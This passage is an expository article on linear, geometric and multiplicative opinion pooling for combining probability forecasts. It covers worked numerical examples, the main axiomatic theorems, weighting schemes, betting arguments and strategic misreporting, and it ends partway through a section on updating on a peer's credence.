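# Linear and geometric opinion pooling for combining probability forecasts

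## Combining several probabilities into one

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities for the same question into one set of probabilities. A formula that does this is called a pooling rule, or opinion pool. Pooling is needed when someone has to act on a forecast and has more than one, such as a government whose climate experts disagree or a statistician with several estimates of the same quantity. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) add less obvious uses, such as checking how accurate a group has been over the years, revising one's own view after hearing the others, or working out whether a company's board is liable for what it did collectively.

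In principle, it would be better than pooling to gather everything the experts know and work out what it implies. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) explain in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* that this rarely happens because it requires knowing each expert's starting assumptions, how strong each expert's evidence is and how much of that evidence overlaps. Pooling is easy to apply because it needs only the final probabilities, but it leaves out information that would often matter a great deal.

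Most of the debate concerns two rules. The linear pool averages the probabilities, while the geometric (or logarithmic) pool averages their logarithms and rescales the result. The two rules give similar results for moderate probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 50% and the geometric pool 48.9%. The results differ much more when someone reports a probability close to zero or one.

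### The two formulas

Suppose two engineers estimate the probability that a dam will fail in the next ten years. One says 10% and the other says 0.1%. The linear pool is the ordinary average, 5.05%. The geometric pool is 1.04%, about a fifth as much.

The geometric pool's 1.04% comes from averaging the log-odds of the two forecasts. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p), so 10% is odds of 1 to 9 and 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here −2.20 and −6.91. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and the scale has no limit in either direction. The average of the two log-odds is −4.55, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 95, or 1.04%. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root gives the same answer, so the equal-weight version for yes/no questions is also called the "geometric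 mean of odds".

Both rules extend to any number of people and outcomes. List the possible outcomes so that exactly one of them must occur, and write Pᵢ(s) for the probability that person i gives to outcome s. Each person gets a weight wᵢ, which is never negative, and the weights sum to one. Then:

Linear pool: P(s) = w₁P₁(s) + … + wₙPₙ(s)

Geometric pool: P(s) = c × P₁(s)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ

The constant c is whatever number makes the pooled probabilities sum to one. In the dam example, with weights of one half, the geometric average for failure is √(0.1 × 0.001) = 0.01, and for survival it is √(0.9 × 0.999) = 0.948. These sum to only 0.958, so the rule divides both by 0.958 and arrives at 1.04% and 98.96%. Dividing both numbers by the same amount leaves their ratio alone, so for a yes/no question the formula simplifies to:

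Pooled odds = (odds₁)^w₁ × … × (oddsₙ)^wₙ

For a continuous quantity, such as a date, the same formulas apply to the curves that describe each forecaster's uncertainty. The linear and geometric pools can then look quite different. If two forecasters have bell curves centred on 2040 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of five years, the linear pool has two humps, one around each of those years. The geometric pool is a single bell curve centred on 2050 with the same standard deviation, so it puts most of its probability on years that both forecasters thought unlikely.

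If the more confident engineer lowers their forecast from 0.1% to 0.01%, the linear pool barely changes, from 5.05% to 5.005%, while the geometric pool falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. In general, with two equally weighted people, a tenfold cut in one person's odds cuts the geometric pool's odds by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, however small they already were. Whether this sensitivity is desirable depends on why the engineer is so confident. If the engineer has inspected the dam and found it sound, a pool that stays at 5% loses most of the information from the inspection. But if the engineer who says 10% inspected the dam and found a crack, while the one who says 0.1% relied on general statistics on dams, the geometric pool of 1.04% is much too close to the less informed engineer's forecast.

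If one engineer says that failure is impossible, the geometric pool for failure is zero whatever the other engineer thinks, because the product contains a zero. Adding a thousand experts at 50% would not change this, as long as the engineer at zero has any weight. The linear pool in the two-person case is 5%. If one person says 0% and another says 100%, the geometric pool is undefined, because every outcome has a product of zero and the products cannot be rescaled to sum to one. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, therefore define the geometric pool only for people who give every outcome some positive probability.

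Judging which pooled number was better takes a long run of forecasts, not just one dam. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time, so that a tenth of the events given a 10% chance happen. Calibration alone is a weak test, since a forecaster could pass it by giving the long-run average rate on every question. Researchers therefore also score forecasts with penalties, so lower scores are better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

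| Pooled forecast | Brier, dam fails | Log, dam fails | Brier, dam stands | Log, dam stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 5.05% | 0.90 | 2.99 | 0.0026 | 0.052 |
| Geometric, 1.04% | 0.98 | 4.56 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |

The linear pool scores slightly worse than the geometric pool if the dam stands and much better if it fails. Its average Brier score is better if events like this one happen more than about 3% of the time, and its average log score is better if they happen more than about 2.6% of the time. We can't tell how often they happen from the two forecasts of 10% and 0.1% alone. A pooled forecast of exactly zero is especially risky because its log score is infinite if the event happens.

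### Where the rules came from

Dietrich and List trace the linear pool to a 1961 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone, "or even Laplace", who wrote on probability a century and a half earlier. Stone considered a group that has to act together, whose members agree on how good each result would be but disagree about how probable the relevant states of the world are. Leonard Savage had already discussed a rule for this situation. For each available action, the group calculates how far it falls short, according to each member's probabilities, of the action that member considers best. The group then chooses the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. Savage remarked that the rule is undemocratic. The number of people who hold a view doesn't affect the calculation, so a view with one supporter counts as much as a view with ninety-nine.

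Stone's alternative was to take a weighted average of the members' probabilities and choose the action with the highest expected utility under that average. Stone called this procedure the Opinion Pool, and equal weights make it democratic. Stone then asked when the group could be sure of doing at least as well, under the true probabilities, as it would have done by following the member whose choice was worst. Stone's two theorems guarantee even this low standard only under restrictive conditions. One covers only groups of two and restricts the true probabilities, and the other restricts the available decisions and their utilities.

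By the end of the 1960s, the standard setting of a committee had an alternative, in which a single decision maker consults several experts. *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (Winkler, 1968) considered a decision maker who knows little about a question and needs to combine the experts' views into one distribution for a formal analysis.

The argument for the geometric pool began with a 1964 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, in which Albert Madansky proposed that a group should get the same result whether it pools its opinions before or after everyone learns the same piece of news. Christian Genest and other statisticians showed in the 1980s that geometric pools meet this requirement, which linear pools in general do not.

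Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed the field in *Combining Probability Distributions*, a critique with an annotated bibliography. They classified the proposed solutions and concentrated on how a group can form a consensus and how an outsider can use experts' opinions, with some attention to group decisions. Koliander and colleagues, writing mainly for engineers who merge the outputs of sensors and statistical models, divide the methods by how the rule is derived. The axiomatic approach starts from properties that a rule should have. The optimization approach looks for the distribution that is closest to all the reports at once. The result depends on how distance is measured. Squared differences lead to the linear pool, and another standard measure leads to a harmonic mean. In the supra-Bayesian approach, a decision maker treats the reports as data and uses them to update their own prior. After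 several decades of work in the field, Koliander and colleagues still find no rule that is best in every situation.

### What the pooled number is for

Dietrich and List think the choice of rule turns on three features of the situation.

The pooled probabilities may be a compromise or a consensus. In a compromise, the members keep their own opinions and use the pooled probabilities only when they speak or act for the group. In a consensus, each member must adopt the pooled probabilities as their own, and so needs a reason to change their mind.

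Fairness and accuracy can also call for different weights. A panel that aims to represent its members fairly might weight them equally even if one has far better judgment than the rest, whereas a panel that only wants the right answer would give that person more weight. Martini and Sprenger (2015) consider the extreme case in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*. A dictatorship is normally out of the question as a way for a group to form its opinion, but they say it may be acceptable if accuracy is all that matters and the dictator is by far the most competent member.

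The remaining feature is how much of their evidence the members share. After a thorough discussion, they may all have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. Without one, each may know things the others don't. If five experts each arrive at 90% from separate evidence, their combined evidence may well justify more than 90%, but neither a linear nor a geometric average can exceed the highest report.

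Dietrich and List conclude that fairness can justify the linear pool but accuracy cannot, even if the more competent members get more weight. For accuracy, they recommend the geometric pool when the experts' information is shared and a multiplicative pool when it is private. The multiplicative pool multiplies the experts' odds instead of averaging, and corrects for their common prior. Dietrich and List reason from axioms about how a group should take in information, so someone who rejects the axioms, or who cares only about scores on past questions, could reasonably disagree.

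### Weights from repeated averaging

Neither formula determines the weights. Genest and McConway (1990), in *Allocating the weights in the linear opinion pool*, reviewed the interpretations of the weights proposed in the literature on the use of experts. Weights can be based on members' past performance, where records exist, or on their opinions of one another.

Morris DeGroot published the best-known version in 1974 as a model of how a committee might reach agreement. The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner defended it in 1981 as an account of rational consensus. Each member divides one unit of trust among all members, including themselves. Each then replaces their opinion with the average of all the opinions, weighted by that trust, and the group repeats this step many times.

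Suppose Ada gives weight 0.8 to her own forecast and 0.2 to Ben's, while Ben gives 0.4 to Ada's and 0.6 to his own. The rows of the trust matrix are then (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). Ada's initial probability is 0.3 and Ben's is 0.6.

| Round | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.384 | 0.432 |
| 3 | 0.394 | 0.413 |

The gap shrinks by 60% each round, and both end up at 0.4. This is a linear pool of the original reports with weights of 2/3 for Ada and 1/3 for Ben, since 2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.4. We can also find the weights without running the rounds, because each person's weight equals the total trust they receive, including from themselves, with each giver's trust multiplied by that giver's weight. If a and b are Ada's and Ben's weights, then a = 0.8a + 0.4b. Together with a + b = 1, this gives a = 2/3. (In linear algebra, the weights are a left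 eigenvector of the trust matrix with eigenvalue 1.) Golub and Jackson (2007) point out in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that Google's PageRank uses a closely related calculation, with links between web pages in place of trust.

Repeated averaging does not always lead to agreement, since two camps that ignore each other can settle on different answers. If a chain of trust leads from every member to every other, repeated averaging converges from every starting point exactly when the network is aperiodic, which means that the lengths of its closed loops of trust have no common divisor above one. If Ada and Ben each adopted the other's number outright, the only loop would have length two, and they would swap 0.3 and 0.6 forever. A member who keeps some weight on their own current opinion creates a loop of length one, so one such member is enough to prevent this.

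Lehrer and Wagner argue that a member who refuses to average is in effect giving everyone else a weight of zero, which is dogmatic if that member has any respect for the others. This gives some support to averaging once. Golub and Jackson describe a setting in which the first round is proper Bayesian updating. Everyone starts with an independent, normally distributed signal of the truth, and the trust weights match how precise each person takes the signals to be. Later rounds are harder to defend because they reuse the same information. Ben's revised figure of 0.48 already gives two fifths of its weight to Ada's original 0.3, but she averages it in as though it were new information.

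Martini and Sprenger review the replies. One is that people who still disagree after the first round have the same reason to average again. Another treats each round as a higher order of expertise, starting with knowledge of the subject and then knowledge of who knows the subject, but this is hard to take seriously by the fifth or sixth order. They also note that the respect people show each other can reflect bias as easily as competence, and that Lehrer and Wagner give no reason to prefer linear averaging to geometric. In an earlier paper with Mark Colyvan, they concluded that the model describes social influence and is not really a theory of how to reach the truth.

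The mathematics supports their central point that convergence need not bring anyone nearer the truth. If the right answer in the example was 0.6, Ben started with it and moved away from it by listening. Larger groups can do better because independent errors can cancel out, and Golub and Jackson work out exactly when they do. When everyone starts with an independent and unbiased signal, the agreed opinion approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest individual weight shrinks to zero. This condition can easily fail. For example, if everyone splits their trust equally between themselves and one famous colleague, who trusts all members equally, that colleague's final weight stays above one third however many people join. The colleague's mistakes therefore continue to affect the agreed opinion. Golub and Jackson also found that the speed of agreement has no bearing on whether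 the group gets it right.

A weighted average does better when more accurate people get more weight. For independent, unbiased estimates of a number, the best weights are inversely proportional to each person's error variance. If one person's variance is 1 and another's is 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which give an expected squared error of 0.8, compared with 1.25 for equal weights. Nobody is likely to know the variances that precisely, but approximate weights can still help. Martini and Sprenger report a result by Dominik Klein and Sprenger showing that any set of weights between the equal ones and the best ones beats the plain average. Weights of 0.65 and 0.35, for example, give an expected squared error of 0.91.

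## What linear and geometric pooling preserve

Many sensible rules can pool the answers to a single yes/no question, but far fewer work when there are three or more possible outcomes, because the pooled probabilities must then be consistent with each other as well as reflect what people reported. The linear pool treats each event separately, so it gives the same answer however finely the possibilities are divided. The geometric pool gives the same answer whether shared evidence is taken into account before or after pooling. With three or more outcomes, no rule has both properties unless it copies one person's probabilities.

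### Averaging as the only event-by-event rule

Suppose three forecasters assess an election with three candidates. Each expects a different winner, and they report probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The median probability for every candidate is 0.1, so the three medians sum to 0.3, but they should sum to 1 because one of the candidates must win. Dividing each median by 0.3 gives every candidate a probability of 1/3, but a candidate's pooled probability then depends on what the forecasters said about the other two.

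Rescaled medians therefore lack eventwise independence, the property that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities people give to that event. If there are at least three possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules with both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation (if everyone holds the same probabilities, the pool returns them unchanged). This is Dietrich and List's version of a result that János Aczél and Carl Wagner proved in 1980 and Kevin McConway proved in 1981. Instead of unanimity preservation, the original papers made the slightly different assumption that the pool gives zero to any event that everyone gives zero.

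To see why the theorem holds, call the candidates A, B and C. Write x for the list of everyone's probabilities for A, and y for the list for B. Each person's probability that A or B wins is the sum of their probabilities for the two, so the list for "A or B" is x + y. By eventwise independence, the pooled probability of each event is some function of its own list. Call these functions F for A, G for B and H for "A or B". The pooled probabilities must add up too, so:

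F(x) + G(y) = H(x + y)

If every forecaster assigns B probability zero, the pool must too. Unanimity preservation guarantees this when the forecasters agree about everything, and eventwise independence extends it to cases where they disagree about other events. Setting y to zero therefore gives F(x) = H(x), and setting x to zero gives G(y) = H(y). All three functions are the same, so F(x) + F(y) = F(x + y).

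Equal changes in a forecaster's report therefore have equal effects on the pool. If one forecaster moves from 10% to 20%, the pool rises by as much as if they had moved from 50% to 60%, whatever the others report. Only a weighted sum has this property and never goes below zero. The weights must sum to one because the pool is 100% when everyone reports 100%.

The weights must also be the same for every event. Otherwise, the pool could adopt the first forecaster's 0.8 for candidate A and the second forecaster's 0.8 for candidate B, and the two probabilities would sum to 1.6. Dietrich and List point out that using the same weights for every event is a drawback, since people often know more about some events than others.

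None of this applies to a single yes/no question, where the pooled probabilities of "yes" and "no" only have to sum to one. The geometric mean of odds meets that condition, and so does the median when the number of forecasters is odd.

### Dividing up the possibilities

McConway also proved that eventwise independence is equivalent to the marginalization property, which means that merging outcomes after pooling gives the same result as merging them before. If the pooled probability of A depends only on the reports about A, then merging B and C cannot change it. Conversely, if merging before pooling never changes the result, we can first merge everything except A into "not A", and the pooled probability of A can then depend only on the reports about A.

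The geometric pool lacks this property. If just the first two forecasters, with (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), are pooled with equal weights, the geometric averages are 0.283, 0.283 and 0.1. These sum to 0.666, so after rescaling candidate C has a 15% chance, even though both forecasters said 10%. If the question had been only whether C would win, the geometric pool would have been 10%.

The extra five points come from the disagreement about A and B. A geometric average is lower than the ordinary average whenever people disagree, and the gap grows with the disagreement, so rescaling moves probability towards outcomes on which people agree. The effect can be very large for dates. In the earlier example of two bell curves centred on 2040 and 2060, both forecasters give about 16% to the period from 2045 to 2055, as does the linear pool, but the geometric pool of the full curves gives it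 68%. The geometric result could be reasonable if the curves were two noisy measurements of the same date, but it's much harder to defend if the forecasters hold rival theories, one of which is right.

Dietrich and List give two practical arguments for eventwise independence. A committee can pool one event at a time, and nobody can change an event's pooled probability by changing which other events are on the list. An organizer who used the geometric pool could raise candidate C's pooled probability from 10% to 15% by asking about A and B separately. But Dietrich and List doubt that the property makes sense for artificial combinations of events. If a panel has views on snow and on wind, it seems odd to ignore them and look only at each member's probability for "snow or wind".

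### Pooling before and after new evidence

The main argument for geometric pooling is that it satisfies external Bayesianity, Madansky's requirement that a group should reach the same forecast whether its members pool their probabilities before or after updating on the same evidence.

Suppose two experts give an event probabilities of 50% and 10%, and then both see evidence that is nine times as likely if the event happens as if it doesn't. Bayes' rule multiplies each expert's odds by nine, which raises the first expert's probability from 50% to 90% and the second's from 10% to 50%.

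| | Pool before the evidence | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30% | 79% | 70% |
| Geometric | 25% | 75% | 75% |

The geometric pool agrees with itself because the evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, and therefore adds that amount to their average. The general proof is nearly as short. Write L(s) for the probability of the evidence if outcome s is true. Updating multiplies each person's probability for s by L(s), apart from rescaling, so the geometric pool of the updated probabilities is proportional to:

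(P₁(s)L(s))^w₁ × … × (Pₙ(s)L(s))^wₙ = P₁(s)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ × L(s)^(w₁ + … + wₙ)

The weights sum to one, so the last factor is L(s). The right-hand side is the result of pooling first and then updating.

If a rule lacks this property, someone who controls when the evidence comes out can influence the result, as Dietrich and List note. In the example, a person who wanted a high number would have the experts pool first.

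Some rules other than geometric pools also have external Bayesianity and unanimity preservation. With an odd number of people and a yes/no question, the median has both, because shared evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor and leaves the same person in the middle. The median is equivalent to a geometric pool that gives all the weight to that person. In 1986 Christian Genest, McConway and Mark Schervish characterized the whole class of externally Bayesian rules, which includes geometric pools whose weights depend on the reports, as long as shared evidence doesn't change the weights. Genest had shown in 1984 that geometric pools are the only rules with both properties if the pooled probability of an outcome must also depend, before rescaling, only on the probabilities people give that outcome. Dietrich and List consider the additional axioms in this literature technical and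 not compelling in themselves.

*A theory of Bayesian groups* (Dietrich, 2019) proves a later theorem with simpler assumptions. For three or more outcomes, geometric pools are the only externally Bayesian rules that never jump when the reports change slightly and are uniform whenever everyone's probabilities are. The theorem allows shared evidence to rule some outcomes out completely, which the older work did not. It also assumes that everyone gives a positive probability to at least one outcome in common.

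### Betting against a board that averages

Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, show how the failure of linear pooling can lead to a guaranteed loss of money. In their example, a company's board is evenly split over two factories, one for anvils and one for balloons. Half the members give the anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and the balloon factory 1/3, and the other half reverse these probabilities. All the members agree that the two factories' chances of success are independent. The board bets according to the average of its members' probabilities.

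A stockbroker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every board member puts the chance of this at 5/9, so the bet is worth about $20,560 and the board accepts. A year later the anvil factory fails. The stockbroker offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The average probability of that is 1/2, which makes the bet worth $18,500, and the board accepts again. It has paid $38,000 and will receive $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds. Had the anvil factory succeeded, the stockbroker would have offered the opposite second bet, with the same result. The board would have lost even if she had announced the whole plan in advance.

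A board that used the geometric pool would have turned down the first bet. The geometric pool gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4, so the chance that exactly one factory succeeds is 1/2 and the bet is worth only $18,500. The board would avoid the loss, but it would be using a different probability from the 5/9 that every member gave.

Russell and colleagues prove that some such conflict is unavoidable. They require only that the pool give the same result whether people rule out outcomes before or after pooling, which is weaker than external Bayesianity. With three or more outcomes, no rule has both this property and eventwise independence unless it makes one person a dictator. They also show that a rule that meets the requirement and treats all people and all outcomes alike must sometimes depart from a probability that everyone shares.

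The proof of the second result uses two experts with forecasts (1/7, 4/7, 2/7) and (4/7, 1/7, 2/7). These are mirror images on the first two outcomes and agree on the third, so a rule that preserved the agreement would have to give (5/14, 5/14, 4/14). Suppose both experts then learn that the first outcome is false. Updating the pool gives 5/9 for the second outcome and 4/9 for the third. But the experts' own updated forecasts for these outcomes are (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), which are again mirror images, so pooling them should give 1/2 to each outcome.

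### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers discuss a similar problem for individuals. In an example by David Christensen that Elkin and Pettigrew retell, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. According to Adam Elga's equal weight view, each friend should think there is a 50% chance that they are the one who is right. The obvious way to apply this view to probabilities is to average them, though the view itself doesn't specify a pooling formula.

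The example of the experts at 50% and 10% shows the problem with this. As peers, they average their views when they learn that they disagree. If they do this before the evidence arrives, they both end up at 79%. If they see the evidence first, they both end up at 70%. Their initial opinions and the evidence are the same in both cases, so it's hard to see why the order should matter.

Russell and colleagues suggest that the geometric pool may be a better way for peers to split the difference. Peers could instead average the probabilities they held before they had any of the evidence, and then update. The geometric pool preserves the idea that peers deserve equal weight, but it has an awkward consequence. Two peers who both give candidate C 10% would have to move to 15% on learning that they disagree about A and B. Christensen's reason for changing one's mind is that a peer disagrees, but these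 two peers agree about C.

### Keeping the average and changing the weights

The betting argument assumes that the weights stay fixed. Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, keeps linear pooling but lets the weights change. Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 that, after new evidence, each person's weight should be proportional to their old weight times the probability they had given to that evidence.

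In the two-expert example, the first expert gave the evidence about 2.8 times the probability that the second did, so the weights go from 50/50 to about 74/26. The weighted average of 90% and 50% is then 79%, the same as pooling first. Changing the weights also protects the company's board. The members who were pessimistic about anvils gave the anvil factory a 2/3 chance of failure, and the others gave it 1/3, so these become the new weights. The balloon factory's chance of failure is then 4/9 instead of 1/2, the second bet is worth about $16,400, and the board refuses to pay $18,000 for it. The drawback is that current opinions alone no longer determine the pool, so someone has to keep track of the weights.

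Julia Staffel objects that the changes can be far too large. Suppose two pollsters have long been equally accurate, then one gives an event a probability of 80% and the other gives it 20%. If the event happens, their weights go from 50/50 to 80/20 after a single forecast. Pettigrew replies that one later forecast can reverse the change, and that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can shift just as sharply. If a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and 1,000 tosses have split evenly between heads and tails, one more head raises the probability of the 80% hypothesis from 50% to 80%. But Staffel's objection still has some force, because exactly one of the coin hypotheses is true, while two pollsters with long and equally good records are both partly right.

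Pettigrew also argues in favor of linear pooling. If a group's probabilities are not a weighted average of its members' probabilities, there is a weighted average that every member expects to be more accurate. This holds for the Brier score and for any other continuous penalty under which people expect their own probabilities to score best. In the election with two forecasters, the geometric pool is (0.425, 0.425, 0.15), and both forecasters expect a better Brier score from the plain average of (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The argument doesn't count against geometric pooling on a single yes/no question, because there the geometric pool always lies between the lowest and highest reports and so is itself a weighted average of them for some choice of weights. Pettigrew also considers only how to summarize what the members think, which can differ from what their combined knowledge supports.

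### Events that everyone considers unrelated

Another common complaint about the linear pool is that it may not preserve probabilistic independence. Two events are independent if the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. (Eventwise independence is a different property.) Suppose two experts both consider X and Y independent. One gives each event 0.9, so the probability of both is 0.81. The other gives each event 0.1, so the probability of both is 0.01. With equal weights, the linear pool is 0.5 for each event and 0.41 for both, but independence would require 0.25.

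The geometric pool, by contrast, keeps X and Y independent in this example. The geometric average is 0.09 for each of their four combinations, so each has probability 0.25 after rescaling. But Genest and Wagner showed in 1987 that with more than four possible outcomes, the geometric pool no longer preserves independence for all pairs of events. This is again because it penalizes disagreement about details.

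For example, suppose two forecasters both give Saturday and Sunday a 50% chance of rain, independently, so each of the four combinations has probability 0.25. They disagree about whether rain on both days would cause a flood. One divides that 0.25 into 0.2 for a flood and 0.05 for no flood, and the other does the reverse. The geometric average for each of these two outcomes is 0.1, so rain on both days gets 0.2 before rescaling and 0.211 after. The pooled chance of rain is 0.474 on each day, so independence would give rain on both days a probability of 0.224. In the pooled forecast, rain on one day makes rain on the other less likely, though both forecasters consider the days independent. Dietrich and List report that Genest and Wagner's result covers all linear, geometric and multiplicative pools except dictatorships.

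Failing to preserve independence may not be a serious problem, because independence is often accidental. Russell and colleagues repeat Wagner's example of a die. If the die is fair, rolling an even number is independent of rolling a multiple of three. Someone who thinks the die is loaded might also happen to assign probabilities that make these events independent, but there is no reason for a pool of the two opinions to preserve this coincidence.

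Pettigrew argues that even people who know that two events don't influence each other can have good reason to treat them as dependent. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and we think the two equally likely. Our probability for heads on each of two tosses is 0.5, but our probability for two heads is 0.41 rather than 0.25, because a first head is strong evidence that the coin favours heads. An equally weighted linear pool of two experts, one who is sure the rate is 90% and one who is sure it is 10%, gives the same numbers. So 0.41 is the right answer for someone who is sure that one of the experts is right but has no idea which.

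Elkin and Gregory Wheeler argue that a group that doesn't preserve independence can lose money for certain. In the example, the group would pay 41p, the pooled probability, for a bet that pays £1 if both events happen. It would then sell the same bet for 25p, the product of the two events' pooled probabilities. Pettigrew replies that the group has no reason to consider 25p a fair price. Dietrich and List hold that a pool should preserve independence that reflects the causal structure of the world but can ignore other independence.

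### Shorter lists of events and dishonest reports

The theorem of Aczél, Wagner and McConway assumes that people have a probability for every combination of the events in question. Real panels rarely do, since five logically unrelated events already generate more than four billion combinations. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, Dietrich and List (2017) therefore allow any list of events that also contains the opposite of each event. A panel might give probabilities to a blizzard and to a rise in interest rates, but not to "a blizzard or a rise in interest rates".

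For many such lists, only linear pools still satisfy both eventwise independence and a suitable form of unanimity preservation. For a wider class of lists, these conditions imply only that the same formula applies to every event, and the formula need not be an average. Dietrich and List also prove versions with stronger unanimity requirements, and some of these versions cover lists of logically unrelated events. But if a panel considers just the blizzard and the interest rates, and the pool need only preserve agreement on each event, the median and the geometric mean of odds both qualify, because any two probabilities for unrelated events are consistent with each other. So the classic theorem is a weak argument for linear pooling on a set of separate yes/no questions.

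All these results assume that people report their beliefs honestly. Suppose one person believes 60%, another reports 20%, and the first wants the pool to match their own belief. Under the linear pool, an honest report gives 40%, while a report of 100% gives exactly 60%. The geometric pool is no harder to manipulate. An honest report gives 38%, and a report of 90% raises it to 60%.

In *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers*, Feys (2026) proves a general version of this for three or more outcomes. No externally Bayesian rule that treats people alike and depends continuously on their reports can stop people from bringing the pool closer to their own opinion, as measured in log-odds, by misreporting it. Feys also lists several recent impossibility results for pooling probabilities, including Dietrich and List (2025), that use different definitions of manipulation or cover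 other kinds of pools.

With only two outcomes, the median avoids the problem. In the polio example, with reports of 20%, 60% and 70%, the median is 60%. The person at 70% cannot raise it by exaggerating, and the person at 20% can move it only by reporting more than 60%, which would push the median further from what they believe.

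## Separate evidence, extremizing and forecasting accuracy

Suppose two well-calibrated experts both give an event a 90% chance. If they have exactly the same evidence, the second forecast adds no information, so the combined probability should be 90%. If each has separate evidence, and both would have said 50% without it, the combined probability should be 98.8%. Linear and geometric pools give 90% in both cases.

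### Multiplying the evidence

The 98.8% follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by the evidence's likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the evidence is if the event happens than if it doesn't). Each expert started at even odds and moved to 9 to 1, so each has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, their ratios multiply, and someone who had both would have odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8%.

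If the experts' common prior was only 20%, their evidence must be stronger. It took each of them from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 9 to 1, a ratio of 36. The combined odds are then 1/4 × 36 × 36 = 324, or 99.7%. The general formula is the multiplicative pool:

Pooled odds = prior odds × (odds₁ / prior odds) × … × (oddsₙ / prior odds)

Multiplying the reported odds without dividing by the prior odds works only if the prior is 50%. Otherwise it counts the prior once for every expert. For example, if two people both give a fair die a 1/6 chance of landing on six, multiplying their odds of 1 to 5 gives 1 to 25, or less than 4%. Dividing by the prior odds, also 1 to 5, gives the correct answer of 1/6. This division can also make the pooled probability lower than every report. If the prior in the two-expert example had been 95%, reports of 90% would mean that both experts had found evidence against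 the event, and the pooled probability would be 81%.

Dietrich and List show that only multiplicative pools give the same result whether one member learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. External Bayesianity, by contrast, concerns evidence that every member receives. If the members' priors differ, Dietrich and List suggest using the geometric pool of the priors as the group's prior, since the priors reflect shared background information. However, people rarely report their priors, and the formula fails if the members' private evidence is correlated or if some members share evidence that others lack.

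### Treating the reports as data

The supra-Bayesian approach, in which a decision maker uses the experts' reports to update their own prior, can handle all these complications. The decision maker must judge how probable those reports would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not.

Suppose each expert always says either 90% or 10%, and the decision maker's prior is 50%. A calibrated expert then says 90% nine times out of ten when the event happens and one time in ten when it doesn't. If the experts share their evidence, the probability that both say 90% is 0.9 if the event happens and 0.1 if not, which gives a posterior of 90%. If their evidence is independent, the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.01, and the posterior is 98.8%. A decision maker who thinks shared and independent evidence equally likely averages the probabilities to get 0.855 and 0.055, which gives a posterior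 of 94.0%. This is slightly lower than the midpoint of 90% and 98.8%, because experts with the same evidence always agree, so their agreement makes it more likely that they share it.

Anyone who accepts Bayesian updating should learn from other people's opinions by treating them as evidence and updating on them, but this requires many probabilities. If five experts can each report any of nine values from 10% to 90%, there are 59,049 possible sets of reports, and the decision maker needs the probability of each set under both outcomes. Dietrich and List doubt that anyone could supply such a model or that a group could agree on one.

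A pooling rule would be more attractive if it gave the supra-Bayesian answer without all this work. Baccelli and Stewart (2023) prove in *Support for Geometric Pooling* that the geometric pool gives this answer under four conditions. The experts start from a common prior that rules nothing out. Each then learns a true fact that eliminates some of the possible outcomes. Everyone knows which facts each expert might have learned. Finally, the experts report their probabilities for every outcome, not just for one event.

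One of their numerical examples can be retold as a detective story. Four suspects, A to D, are equally likely to be guilty. One detective clears D and gives the other three 1/3 each. Another clears B and C and gives A and D 1/2 each. Only A fits both detectives' evidence, and the geometric pool gives A 100% because each of the other suspects gets a zero from one of the detectives. The linear pool gives A only 42% and still gives D 25%. In the geometric pool a single zero rules out a suspect, which is the usual complaint about the method but a reason to use it here.

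Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, are not convinced that this supports geometric pooling in particular. A version of the harmonic mean gives the same answer, and so does a rule that ignores everything in the other person's report except which probabilities are zero. If the priors differ, the geometric pool also blends them, which may be unwelcome to someone who only wants the other person's evidence. A detective who reports a probability for every suspect has already revealed who has been cleared, so it would be easier just to ask who has been cleared. The weights also make no difference in Baccelli and Stewart's theorem, as long as none is zero and they sum to one. Because the theorem relies entirely on the zero probabilities, it offers little guidance when every report lies strictly between 0% and 100%.

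### Learning from a peer

Suppose you give candidate X a 40% chance of winning an election, and an equally competent and well-informed columnist says 80%. Averaging gives 60%, while multiplying the odds gives 73%. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) calls the multiplication rule "upco". It is the multiplicative pool with a prior of 50%.

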